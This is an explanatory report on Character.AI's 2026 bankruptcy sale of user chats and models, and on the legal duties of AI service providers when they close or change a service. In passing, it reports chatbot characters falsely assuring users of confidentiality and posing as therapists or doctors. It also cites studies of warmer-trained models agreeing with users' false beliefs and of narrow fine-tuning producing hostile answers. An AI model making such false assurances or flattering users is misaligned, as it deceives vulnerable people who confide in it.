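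*DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the July policy's "Business Transfers" clause, which allows the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a merger, a financing or a sale of its assets. The Trustee called this ambiguous because it mentions disclosing personal information but not transferring or selling it. The states pointed to another line, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Character.AI replied that the law did not require an ombudsman because its policy permitted the sale, but that it was willing to accept one "under appropriate circumstances".

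The company can reasonably argue that the transfer clause lets a buyer keep the information, since the clause covers disclosures at the "closing" of an asset sale and would make little sense otherwise. The promise not to sell personal information may also reflect California's privacy law, whose definition of a sale generally excludes data transferred to the buyer of a business in a bankruptcy. But few users know that definition, and someone who read the promise could easily think their chats would never be sold. The ombudsman in the 23andMe case had doubts even though that company's policy was much clearer.

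Some users had received a simpler promise from the characters themselves. Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026) describes a letter to the bankruptcy judge in which the Consumer Federation of America quoted one character telling a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The letter enclosed a January 2026 report by a researcher who had tried five of the site's most popular therapist and psychiatrist characters. All five described the conversation as confidential. The test was small, but it covered the characters users were most likely to confide in.

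These replies probably do not count as a privacy policy under section 363. A language model produced them because they resemble what a therapist would say, and nobody at the company had decided to promise confidentiality. They could still support a claim under consumer protection law, which covers misleading statements more generally. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot had given a customer about fares. The comparison is imperfect because the airline's chatbot was meant to answer customers' questions, while Character.AI tells users to treat what its characters say as fiction. But a distressed person talking to a "therapist" might not realise that this warning also applied to a promise of confidentiality.

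### The ombudsman and the states

The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia entered the case two days after the bankruptcy filing. On 29 October they joined the US Trustee in calling for an ombudsman. They argued that Character.AI had not made clear that it wanted to sell its whole platform as well as a licence to Disney. The next day Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), which cites MLex.

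By 18 November the court had ordered an appointment, and the US Trustee had chosen Lucy Thompson (also spelled Thomson), a data privacy expert. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) describes her task as reviewing any sale involving accounts, chats, sensitive personal information, AI-related assets or the running of the platform. This is much broader than the Bankruptcy Code's list of names, addresses and numbers, and would allow her to consider the models too. She had less than three weeks before the sale hearing.

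The buyer's identity was also in dispute. On 14 November Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the platform. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some liabilities. It had existed for one day, and its contract did not name any investors or a parent company. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing it. The US Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the choice of bidder, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. This did not mean they had approved the transfer of users' data, which is to be decided at the sale hearing.

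By late November, the opposing coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. They argued that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and would not limit what the buyer could do with the chats. In a filing of 20 November, they asked the judge to exclude some kinds of sensitive data and models trained on them.

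The proposed sale also included users' IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to people it flagged. A new operator could use these scores to notice sooner that someone was in crisis, but an advertiser or insurer could use them in ways that harm that person.

The states say the sale covers the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces the larger figure to a complaint by Kentucky, which put it at 21.6 million based on the company's own records. According to the US Trustee's objection, the service has 12 million monthly active users worldwide, so millions of the US accounts must be dormant. Keeping the service running does little for people who left it long ago, and they are the least likely to hear that their old chats are for sale.

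### What the buyer would get

Character.AI signed a sale contract with Smirks and Pangs on 16 November, before the auction. The contract depends on a court order approving the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). It would also shield the buyer from claims over past conversations. Character.AI's statements in the contract about users' consent, age checks and minors expire when the sale closes, and the buyer does not commit to any privacy rules afterwards.

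The buyer has an obvious reason to avoid asking for consent, because many users, especially those with dormant accounts, would not reply, and it would be paying for data it could not use. Saubestre argues that the buyer should at least need users to opt in, because they agreed to the privacy policy long before anyone was considering a sale. She expects the buyer to be bound by the old policy unless users agree to a change. The states complain that the contract itself contains no such duty, so users would have to rely on regulators to enforce the general law.

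The auction produced two winning bids, which the company announced on 2 December:

| | The platform | The technology licence |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC | Disney Worldwide Services, Inc. |
| Price | More than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash | $20 million |
| What it would get | Brand, website, apps, AI models and certain other assets | Non-exclusive, perpetual licence to certain intellectual property, and certain legal claims |
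| Users' personal data | Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories | Apparently none, according to the US Trustee's reading of Disney's original bid |

If the Smirks and Pangs deal does not close, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform. Both winning bids still need Judge Shannon's approval. Character.AI expects to complete the sales around 31 December if it gets that approval, and the ombudsman can advise the court before then.

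In its auction announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company rejected reports that it was selling user data to a "data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs would continue to run the platform, and that users' information was moving with it so that users could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This argument is serious because millions of active users could lose their companions' memories overnight if the court approved the sale of the app but blocked the transfer of the chats. Many would experience that as another disruption, even though the aim was to protect them.

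However, this meets only half of the standard in the Toysmart settlement, which required the buyer to take over the whole business and follow the old privacy policy. Character.AI's announcement describes the buyer as committed to high standards of safety and privacy, but the contract signed in November did not require it to maintain them. The buyer would also acquire the app's advertising network accounts, according to Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026). A company can keep a companion app running and still use its chats for advertising, one of the uses that privacy groups fear. The final terms may be stricter, since the contract predates the auction and the judge can refuse to approve the sale without further conditions.

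### How would anyone find the minors?

Character.AI has announced that it will not transfer under-18 users' accounts or associated data to Smirks and Pangs, a major change from the sale that the states had opposed. But the figure of 2.1 million minors' accounts covers only those "declared under 18" (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026), so it leaves out children who are recorded as adults because they entered a false date of birth.

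There may be many such users. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* summarises an allegation that the platform lacked meaningful age verification. Character.AI has since introduced age checks, but these could not cover people who had already left. To find minors among dormant accounts, the company would have to contact users again or look for clues in old records, such as a mention of school. Software that searched for these clues would have to read the private conversations that the exclusion is meant to protect.

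It would also make mistakes in both directions. Suppose that 19 million accounts belong to people who said they were adults, and that 10% of these people were really minors. A system that identified 80% of the minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults would have these results:

- Minors' accounts correctly excluded: 1.9 million × 0.80 = 1.52 million
- Minors' accounts transferred by mistake: 1.9 million × 0.20 = 380,000
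- Adults' accounts wrongly excluded: 17.1 million × 0.05 = 855,000

These rates are invented, and nobody has published reliable ones for Character.AI's accounts. A stricter system would miss fewer children but cut off more adults from their companions. The company could reduce that harm by letting active users prove their age before it excluded their accounts. It could automatically exclude dormant accounts where the user's age was in doubt.

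Another problem is users who have since turned 18, such as someone who used the app at 15 in 2023. The announcement refers to the accounts of "under-18 users", which could mean people who are under 18 at the time of the sale. On that reading, everything this person wrote as a child would go to the buyer. Excluding all messages written before a user turned 18 would solve this, at least where the company knows the user's real date of birth.

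It is also unclear from the announcement what will happen to the data left behind. Character.AI could delete the data, but some may be evidence in lawsuits over harm to children, and the company would have to keep that evidence secure while it winds up its business. Teenagers who still use the app to make videos and stories may lose their accounts, and would need to save anything they wanted to keep before the sale closed.

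### What does deleting the chats achieve?

Deleting stored chats prevents anyone from reading them, leaking them, using them to target advertisements or training another model on them. But it does not change a model already trained on them, and that model does not contain conversations as separate files that someone can find and remove.

In most cases, a single chat probably has only a small effect on a model trained on it, spread over many parameters. But models sometimes memorise passages, especially ones repeated often in the training data, and can reproduce them when given a suitable opening. Jones warns that personal information may remain in a model and that people can sometimes recover it. Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it trains models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. It is unclear whether the data included the chats of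 Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose mother sued the company after his suicide.

The company could filter the model's replies to stop it from revealing names and phone numbers, but the information might still be in the parameters. It could try "unlearning", further training to weaken the influence of particular data, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. The most reliable method is to discard the model and train a new one without the chats. If Character.AI's current models are other developers' models that it trained further, it could go back to the originals and repeat only that last stage.

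American regulators have required companies to destroy models before, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. In 2022 the FTC's case against WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, a weight-loss service for children, ended in an order to destroy models built with personal information from children under 13. An earlier FTC order required the photo app Everalbum to destroy models built with its users' biometric information. The states cited such cases in their objection to the Character.AI sale.

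Both precedents concerned data that the FTC believed companies had collected or used improperly, and both ended in settlements. Kentucky similarly claims that Character.AI failed to disclose that it was using children's data to train its AI model, according to Law360's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety*. But no court has decided that claim, so Judge Shannon would have to consider whether an unproven allegation justifies reducing the value of the sale, and therefore the money for creditors.

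In Europe, a buyer could face trouble over a model it had no part in training. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that authorities could order the deletion of a model developed with unlawfully processed data. It also expects a company that uses someone else's model to make appropriate checks on whether the developer broke the law. Smirks and Pangs would therefore have reason to investigate the models' training data for its own protection.

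The information needed for such checks may exist. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone reviews them. If the records are accurate, they could show which models were trained on minors' chats, and the judge could exclude those models and let the rest be sold.

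The US Trustee found no apparent transfer of personal data in Disney's bid, but Disney would get a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. If the licence covers models trained on users' chats, Disney could benefit from the conversations without receiving a copy of them.

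## Do safety commitments bind whoever runs the product next?

A safety commitment binds the next operator of an AI product if it rests on a law, an order that covers successors or a contract the new operator has accepted. A company's own promises usually bind only that company. Even a duty that survives a sale can go unmet if the new operator changes the model or loses the people who kept the safeguards working.

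### What makes a safeguard last

The table shows what usually happens to each kind of safeguard when a buyer takes a product but not the company behind it.

| Source of the safeguard | Example | Does it bind the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | California's rules on how companion chatbots respond to suicidal users | Yes, as soon as the buyer runs the service |
| Regulator's order or settlement | An FTC order that covers a company's "successors and assigns" | Often, but a buyer in a bankruptcy sale may dispute it |
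| Contract | A model supplier's rules on acceptable use | Only if the buyer takes on the contract or signs a similar one |
| Voluntary promise | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | Usually not, unless the buyer makes the promise too |
| In-house practice | Staff checks on risky conversations | No |

If a buyer acquires the whole company, the company's safety commitments normally stay in place at first, but the new owner can drop a voluntary safeguard as easily as the old one could.

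A statute can bind a product's next operator without mentioning successors, because it applies to anyone who does what it regulates. California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026 to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. More chatbot safety laws take effect in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut on 1 January 2027, according to a press release summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Character.AI expects to complete its sale the day before.

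It is less obvious who must carry out a legal duty towards the old company's customers. When General Motors sold most of its business in bankruptcy in 2009, the court settled this in the sale order, which required the buyer to meet the reporting and recall requirements of federal vehicle safety law for cars the old company had made. A judge could include a similar term in the sale of a chatbot, for example requiring the buyer to follow up on users the seller had flagged as at risk.

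Regulators' orders often cover a company's successors. The FTC's 2021 order against the photo app Everalbum, for instance, applies to the company "and its successors and assigns". Such orders usually also require the company to tell the FTC about a sale, merger or dissolution, and to give the resulting business a copy of the order.

That wording may not be enough in bankruptcy. The airline TWA settled a sex discrimination case by promising travel vouchers to flight attendants, and American Airlines then bought TWA's assets in a section 363 sale. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, where Character.AI's case is taking place, decided that American did not have to honour the vouchers. A regulator would have a stronger case than the flight attendants did, because a rule about how an app must operate in future is different from a debt for past conduct. Having the buyer accept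 the rule in writing would still be safer.

The states negotiated with Character.AI over safety terms but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny. A signed settlement could have named the company's successors as bound by those terms. Without one, the states have to ask the bankruptcy judge to put their terms in the sale order.

A buyer can inherit some safeguards through contracts. The News International reports that the Character.AI sale includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure. If any of them limits what a customer may do with a supplier's model, the buyer will have to follow that limit or risk losing access to the model. Normally only the supplier can enforce such a term, so it gives users no rights.

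### What the Character.AI contract would do

In the sale contract of 16 November 2026, Character.AI made statements about age checks and minors. Statements like these exist to protect the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, and are not safety commitments. Rijo notes that none of them appeared in the template Character.AI had filed 11 days earlier. If one turns out to be false, the buyer may be able to cancel the deal or claim compensation, but that protection would end at closing, when the statements expire. Users are not parties to the contract, so they probably could not have enforced the statements even before closing.

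The contract also requires the judge's order to find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the closing, which concerns what Character.AI did in the past. The order must also not impose obligations that the buyer has not accepted, a term that concerns what Smirks and Pangs may do in future.

Bankruptcy sales commonly protect buyers from old claims, and a practical argument for this is that legal risk can deter buyers. Before its bankruptcy, Character.AI sought a buyer among 28 candidates and received one unusable offer. The company's banker blamed the risk of lawsuits and regulation, according to *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026). If nobody buys the app, it may close, and people with claims against the company will have less money to share.

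This argument is much weaker for future duties, because a buyer can estimate the cost of age checks and crisis staff but not of lawsuits that nobody has filed yet. Judge Shannon could therefore protect Smirks and Pangs from old claims and still attach safety conditions to the sale. The buyer might then withdraw, but the app would not necessarily close, because there is a backup bidder.

The final bid raised the price and changed one important term: under-18 users' accounts and data will no longer go to the buyer. Character.AI announced the result without mentioning any change to the liability finding, the ban on new obligations or the expiry of its own statements. Anyone can object to changes in the contract at the sale hearing, under the court-approved procedure in the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*.

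Leaving the old accounts out of the sale does not stop minors from using the app under its new owner. A 15-year-old could open a new account the next day, and what that user could do would depend on the buyer's rules and age checks.

Character.AI announced that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, intends to keep up the company's "high safety and privacy standards". The buyer has given this public assurance only through Character.AI. The assurance has some value because regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception. But it is too vague for anyone to tell whether the buyer has broken it, and the states dispute that Character.AI's standards were high. A specific promise, such as keeping open-ended chat closed to under-18s for at least two years, would be much easier to enforce.

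### What the states want from a buyer

Several of the states' nine conditions concern privacy, advertising and the use of chats to train models. Bot Mutiny describes the others, which would require a buyer to:

- check users' ages without relying only on the date of birth they enter
- restrict open-ended chat for minors
- remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- have safeguards for users in crisis
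- stop making misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human

Character.AI already restricts minors' chats, but the states consider this inadequate. The restriction covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors and does not apply to a feature called Stories. It is also voluntary, and the states warn that a purchaser could reverse it. Giella describes other measures the company announced in 2026, including mental-health resources for users who express suicidal thoughts and closer monitoring of conversations. A buyer could also abandon any part of these that the law does not require.

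The sale order's condition on characters posing as professionals responds to specific allegations. In January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General filed a complaint alleging that characters titled "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors" gave minors mental-health advice. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. Since January 2026, California law has prohibited AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care. That law would apply to Smirks and Pangs whatever the sale order contained, but users in states without such a law would depend more on the order.

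Most of these conditions would be useful only if somebody checked that the buyer met them. A buyer could install an age check that children pass easily and still report that it had complied. The order could require an independent test of the age checks and crisis responses, with results sent to the states. It could also require the buyer to pass the same duties on to any later buyer.

### Injury claims and evidence

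Character.AI's bankruptcy filing automatically paused most lawsuits against it. People who say its chatbots harmed them have to submit their claims in the bankruptcy case, although a federal district court must hold any trial over a personal injury or death. Once the app has been sold free of old claims, these people can be paid only from the company's remaining assets and any insurance.

Lenders with rights over the company's property are usually paid first, along with the costs of the bankruptcy. Suppose that $20 million then remains for other creditors, whose claims total $200 million. Each would receive 10 cents on the dollar, so a family would get only $500,000 even if a court recognised its $5 million claim in full.

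Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Character.AI were settling some families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. If Character.AI still owed any family money in October, that family became one of its creditors.

The pause does not stop a state from enforcing its safety laws, although the state cannot collect a fine outside the bankruptcy case. Kentucky can therefore continue its suit against Character.AI. But if it wins an order after the sale, that order may be against a company that no longer runs a chatbot. Kentucky would then have to show that the order binds the buyer or start a new case. It has also sued the founders, who are not bankrupt.

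Congress has made an exception for consumer borrowers. If a bankrupt company sells their loans, section 363(o) of the Bankruptcy Code lets them keep their claims and defences against the buyer. States raised similar concerns in the bankruptcy of Solar Mosaic, which lent money for home solar panels, and asked the judge to ensure that consumer protection claims would survive the sale (Cameron, 2025, *States Want Consumer Claims Saved In Solar Mosaic Sale*). Chatbot users have no such exception, although their injuries may be far more serious than a bad loan.

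A liability finding would not protect a buyer from claims about its own conduct. After the General Motors sale, another federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that drivers could sue the new company for its own conduct. It also allowed some older claims because the old company had known about a dangerous ignition switch and had not properly notified the affected drivers. The ruling does not bind the Delaware court, but both points could matter for Character.AI. Smirks and Pangs would receive risk scores for adult users whom the company had flagged. If one of those users came to harm after the sale, the buyer would struggle to argue that it had no warning. Former users could also argue that a notice on the company's blog was not enough to end claims they did not yet know they had.

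To prove a claim, an injured person may need the exact version of the model, the character's hidden instructions and the filter's records as well as the chat, because these could show why the chatbot gave a particular reply. They may also need internal test results, which could show whether the company knew about the danger. A sale may split this evidence among several owners, and a buyer that moves to a new model may have no reason to keep the old one. The company that sold the product may also run out of money to store whatever evidence it still has.

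According to Bot Mutiny, the states say that Character.AI has already given bidders information about its safety failures and possible legal problems that it has not given to the court, the states or users. The judge could require the buyer and the seller to preserve this information and give injured people access to it. That would cost far less than making the buyer pay those people's claims.

### Why a safeguard can fail on a new model

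Replacing a product's model can weaken its safeguards even if nobody removes them. Some safeguards are part of the old model, and the new model's safety training may leave different gaps. Developers also tailor a product's instructions and filters to how a particular model behaves, so these may work less well with a new one.

An app might instruct its model never to break character. When a user mentioned suicide, the old model may have ignored this instruction and given a crisis line number. A new model that is better at following instructions could stay in character as a villain or a jealous lover, which would make the product more dangerous.

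Crisis responses can also depend on how the model formats its replies. An app might instruct the model to add a hidden code when someone seems to be in danger, and use separate software to look for the code and display a helpline. If the new model writes the code slightly differently, the software may miss it and show no helpline, even though the model detected the crisis.

A filter trained on the old model's mistakes can become less effective when the product moves to a new model. Suppose the old model produces 20 harmful replies in every 10,000 and the new one only 10. The filter blocks 95% of the old model's harmful replies but only 70% of the new model's, which are worded less like its training examples. Three harmful replies in every 10,000 would then reach users, up from one with the old model.

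- Harmful replies that reach users with the old model: 20 × 0.05 = 1
- Harmful replies that reach users with the new model: 10 × 0.30 = 3

Users see three times as many harmful replies with the new model, even though it is twice as safe on its own. A company that tested only the model would expect them to see fewer.

Tests show that replacing a model can make safety better or worse. In October 2025 the Center for Counting Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. It judged that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52. If the answers are treated as independent, the gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15). OpenAI replied that the group had used the API rather than ChatGPT itself, and that the test missed recent improvements. The first objection also matters for other companies that use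 the API, because they do not get all of ChatGPT's protections with the model. Keeman and Keeman compared GPT-4o with a smaller GPT-5 model and found that the newer model detected crises better but gave less safe advice.

Further training can weaken safety even if the company keeps the same model. A buyer that acquires a companion's model may want to train it to be more appealing. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford trained five language models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often on tasks that included medical questions and conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a buyer that relied on those tests would miss the problem.

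Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, so developers can't assume it will affect only what they intend. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The researchers chose both the training data and the questions to study this effect, so the figure doesn't predict what ordinary training would do.

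A sale order that only required the buyer to "keep existing safeguards" would therefore miss some of these failures, because users could become less safe even with every filter and instruction still in place. A better order would require a result, such as a minimum rate of correct responses from the whole product in a fixed set of simulated crises, and a new test before each change of model.

### When the staff leave or the updates stop

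Safeguards also depend on people who know how those safeguards fail. Staff may have learned which banned characters users recreate under new names, or which slang for self-harm a filter misses, and they may never have written much of this down.

A company can lose staff without any change in its legal duties. Character.AI remained responsible for its chatbots after its co-founders and some researchers left for Google under a 2024 agreement. It is unclear how many of those who left worked on safety, so there is no good evidence that the deal itself made the product more dangerous.

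The company added some safeguards after the deal. It appears to have blocked accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17 from some of its most popular characters while it faced two lawsuits over minors, according to a test in Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators*. Legal pressure may have affected its safeguards more than the loss of researchers did. But these users had given their real ages, so the test does not show whether the company could protect children who had lied about theirs.

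Such a licence can also leave unclear who is responsible for past harm. A Texas lawsuit filed in December 2024 named Character.AI, its founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Rijo. In May 2025, a judge in a similar Florida case allowed claims against Google to go ahead. The January 2026 settlements left open how much responsibility a company takes on when it licenses a chatbot's technology and hires its creators.

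The 2026 sale could remove more of the staff. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce, although it is not buying the app. The states say the November contract requires Smirks and Pangs to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer. The buyer may hire others or bring in its own specialists, but the contract doesn't require it to have any safety engineers or moderators on its first day.

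Character.AI's losses will make its safety commitments harder to keep. The company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy, so the $24.7 million in cash that Smirks and Pangs bid would cover only about three months of losses. The buyer will save money if much of the staff goes to Disney, but some of those savings could come from cuts to safety work. The sale order could require the seller's safety staff to help the buyer for a few months, paid from the sale proceeds if necessary.

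After a complete closure, nobody may be left to repair a device that people still use. Humane's AI Pin lost most of its functions when its servers closed, which also reduced what an attacker could do with it. A Moxie robot that a family has revived with OpenMoxie, however, still has a camera and microphone and runs on the home network. If someone finds a security flaw in the robot, its owners will have to stop using it or hope that volunteers can fix it.

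Someone who buys a failed company's web domain can also gain access to its accounts. In January 2025 Dylan Ayrey of the security firm Truffle Security reported buying a failed start-up's domain, recreating former employees' email addresses and using them to sign in to services the company had never closed, including ChatGPT, Slack and a system with staff records. A failed companion company could expose its users' messages in the same way if it kept them in a support system. Devices that still contacted the old domain could also send data to its new owner. Keeping a domain usually costs a few dollars a year, but somebody has to remain responsible for renewing it.

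## What must a provider do by law before it ends or changes a service?

A provider can usually close an AI product whenever it chooses, although it may owe users money, information or copies of their data. EU law imposes duties of all three kinds. The companion chatbot laws of California and New York impose none of them, so American users must rely on general privacy and consumer law. China's rules require notice of a closure but set no minimum notice period.

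Suppose a companion app announces on 1 June that it will close on 1 July. Some people use it for free, some pay €10 a month, and others have paid €120 for a year or €300 for lifetime access.

### Notice and refunds in the EU

EU consumer law does not set a minimum life for a digital service. The European Commission's *On the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026), a formal reply to a petition about discontinued games, explains which existing rules apply when a service closes. Before selling a subscription, a provider must tell customers how long the contract lasts and how either side can end it. Once it has decided to close the service, it must tell existing users, because the news could affect what they buy. For example, a provider that decides in April to close a service should not sell annual subscriptions in May without a warning.

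None of these rules sets a specific number of days' notice. But a contract term that lets a company close a service without a clear reason or reasonable notice may be unfair, and unfair terms do not bind consumers. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms does not require notice where there are "serious grounds", which could cover a chatbot that is putting users in danger. For an ordinary commercial closure, 30 days may be reasonable for someone who pays monthly, but it is harder to defend for someone who bought lifetime access a week earlier.

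The rules on refunds come from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), which covers digital content and services. A service must have the "continuity" that consumers can reasonably expect, given its type and what the company has said in public. An app that advertised "a friend for life" would therefore raise expectations more than one sold as an experiment. If the company closes the app sooner than users could reasonably expect, they can end the contract and claim back part of what they paid in advance:

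- Someone who paid €10 on 16 June for the next 30 days would get €5.
- Someone who paid €120 on 1 March for a year would get €80.
- Someone who paid €300 for lifetime access a year before the closure would get €240 if a court decided that the app should have lasted five years.

The five years are an assumption, and the Commission wants courts to assess each case based on the marketing, the type of service and how long it lasted. It also expects companies to refund unspent in-app currency. A company has 14 days to pay after a user says they are ending the contract. Free users have no payment to recover, but the directive still covers them if the company uses their personal data for purposes such as advertising.

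These are the Commission's interpretations, and as of June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on the directive. The Commission plans to publish a review of the directive by the end of 2026 that covers how it applies when a company discontinues a service.

A separate directive makes sellers responsible for devices that depend on a digital service, generally for at least two years. A European who bought a talking robot from a shop could therefore claim against the shop even if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt.

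### When the provider changes the service

The EU directive has more specific rules for a provider that keeps a service open but changes it. The provider may make changes beyond those needed to meet its contract only if the contract allows them and gives a "valid reason". It must explain the change clearly and cannot charge extra for it. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for a user, the provider must also explain it to them reasonably far in advance, by email or in another form they can keep.

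That user can leave free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later, and get a refund for the remaining period. A company can avoid this by letting users keep the old version at no extra cost. Character.AI roughly does so as long as PipSqueak 2 stays in its Legacy menu.

A new model could easily make a companion chatbot worse for its user, although a court would have to decide whether a colder manner counts as worse. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and announced it the same day, which seems hard to reconcile with a duty to warn European subscribers in advance. OpenAI could reply that GPT-5 was an improvement, or that any loss was minor.

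The right to leave does little to help someone who is attached to an AI companion, because leaving means losing it. If the company breaks the rules on changes, users may be able to demand that it fix the service, unless this would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. A company that had already shut down the old model would probably argue that both exceptions apply.

### What can users take with them?

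The GDPR gives people two overlapping rights to copies of their data. Under the right of access, they can get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The right to data portability covers only data they have "provided" to the company and that it processes by automated means under a contract or with their consent. But the company must supply that data in a machine-readable format, and send it directly to another service if the person asks and this is technically feasible. Under guidelines EU regulators adopted in 2017, "provided" data includes records of a person's activity, but not conclusions the company has drawn from those records.

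When a user ends a contract under Directive 2019/770, the company must return some material that is not personal data, such as a fictional character's description, if the user "provided or created" it. The directive exempts content with no use outside the service, but this probably doesn't exclude character descriptions, since people already paste them into rival apps. A bigger problem is that the duty depends on the user having a right under the directive to end the contract, so it may not apply if the company lawfully ends a monthly subscription itself.

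The table applies these rules to the parts of a companion.

| Part of the companion | Can a European user get a copy? | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes, in a machine-readable format | GDPR portability |
| The model's replies | Probably, where they contain information about the user | GDPR access |
| Memory summaries about the user | Yes, but perhaps not in a format another app can import | GDPR access |
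| A persona the user wrote | Usually | Directive 2019/770, or the GDPR if it contains the user's personal data |
| A persona or hidden instructions the company wrote | Usually not | None, apart from any personal data in them |
| The underlying model | No | None |

The law is least clear about the model's replies. The user did not write them, so the right to portability probably does not cover them. A reply such as "I hope your sister's operation went well" contains information about the user and belongs in an access copy, while a paragraph of pure fiction may not. But a conversation without the replies is of little use to another app, and sorting them would probably cost the company more than exporting them all.

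A GDPR request may also take too long. A company normally has a month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. Someone who asked for their data on 20 June might get it on 20 July, almost three weeks after the app closed. The company would still have to answer, but by then it might have no staff to do so. An export button available from 1 June would avoid the delay.

After the closure, the company should delete whatever data it no longer needs, even if no user asks, although it can keep some records for purposes such as legal claims. The GDPR does not set a minimum period for users to retrieve their conversations before deletion. A company that deleted everything on 2 July might therefore meet its duty to erase data, even though users who heard about the closure too late could no longer retrieve their conversations.

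The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives more protection to customers who switch between "data processing services", a category designed mainly for cloud computing. As adopted in 2023, it lets a provider require up to two months' notice from the customer. The transfer should then normally take no more than 30 days, during which the old provider must keep the service running. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. This data includes outputs as well as inputs, so it would cover a companion's replies. It excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, which would normally rule out the model.

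These rules may not help users of the imagined app. Online software can count as a data processing service, but the definition requires on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, and it isn't clear that someone chatting with a character is buying that. The process also starts when a customer decides to switch, not when a provider decides to close. The rules are more likely to help the company behind the app move its own data to a different cloud supplier. If they did cover the app's users, the company would have to keep their records available well past 1 July.

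### What do American companion laws require?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does not require a provider to announce a closure, export conversations or support users afterwards. It bars a companion from "engaging with users" without a crisis protocol, so in the example, crisis referrals and reminders for minors to take a break would have to keep working until the last reply on 1 July. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but closing the app is not a violation.

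New York's AI companion law does not require operators to give notice of closure, offer data export or continue support. It has been in force since 5 November 2025 (Nelson Mullins, *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*), and its five sections cover definitions, requirements, notifications, enforcement and severability (New York State Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models*, 2025). Operators must detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). They must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human (Counsel Stack, *N.Y. General Business § 1702*).

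More recent bills also focus on safety. LegiScan's *CA SB300* records a 2026 proposal to amend the section of California's law on crisis responses and minors. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors. In Congress, the GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to freeze existing chatbot accounts until users proved their age. The freeze would disrupt service for many adults. A provider that closed an app after 1 January 2027 would also need to check the state chatbot laws due to take effect that day.

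California's general privacy law is more useful than its companion law to someone who wants their chats. Companies above certain size thresholds must give Californians a copy of their personal information on request, in a machine-readable format where feasible, and delete it if asked. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that the copy must include inferences the company has drawn about a person, which seems to cover memory summaries. But companies have 45 days to respond and can extend this by another 45. If an app closes after 30 days' notice, even someone who asked on the first day might not receive their copy until after the closure.

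### Unfair practices and the FTC

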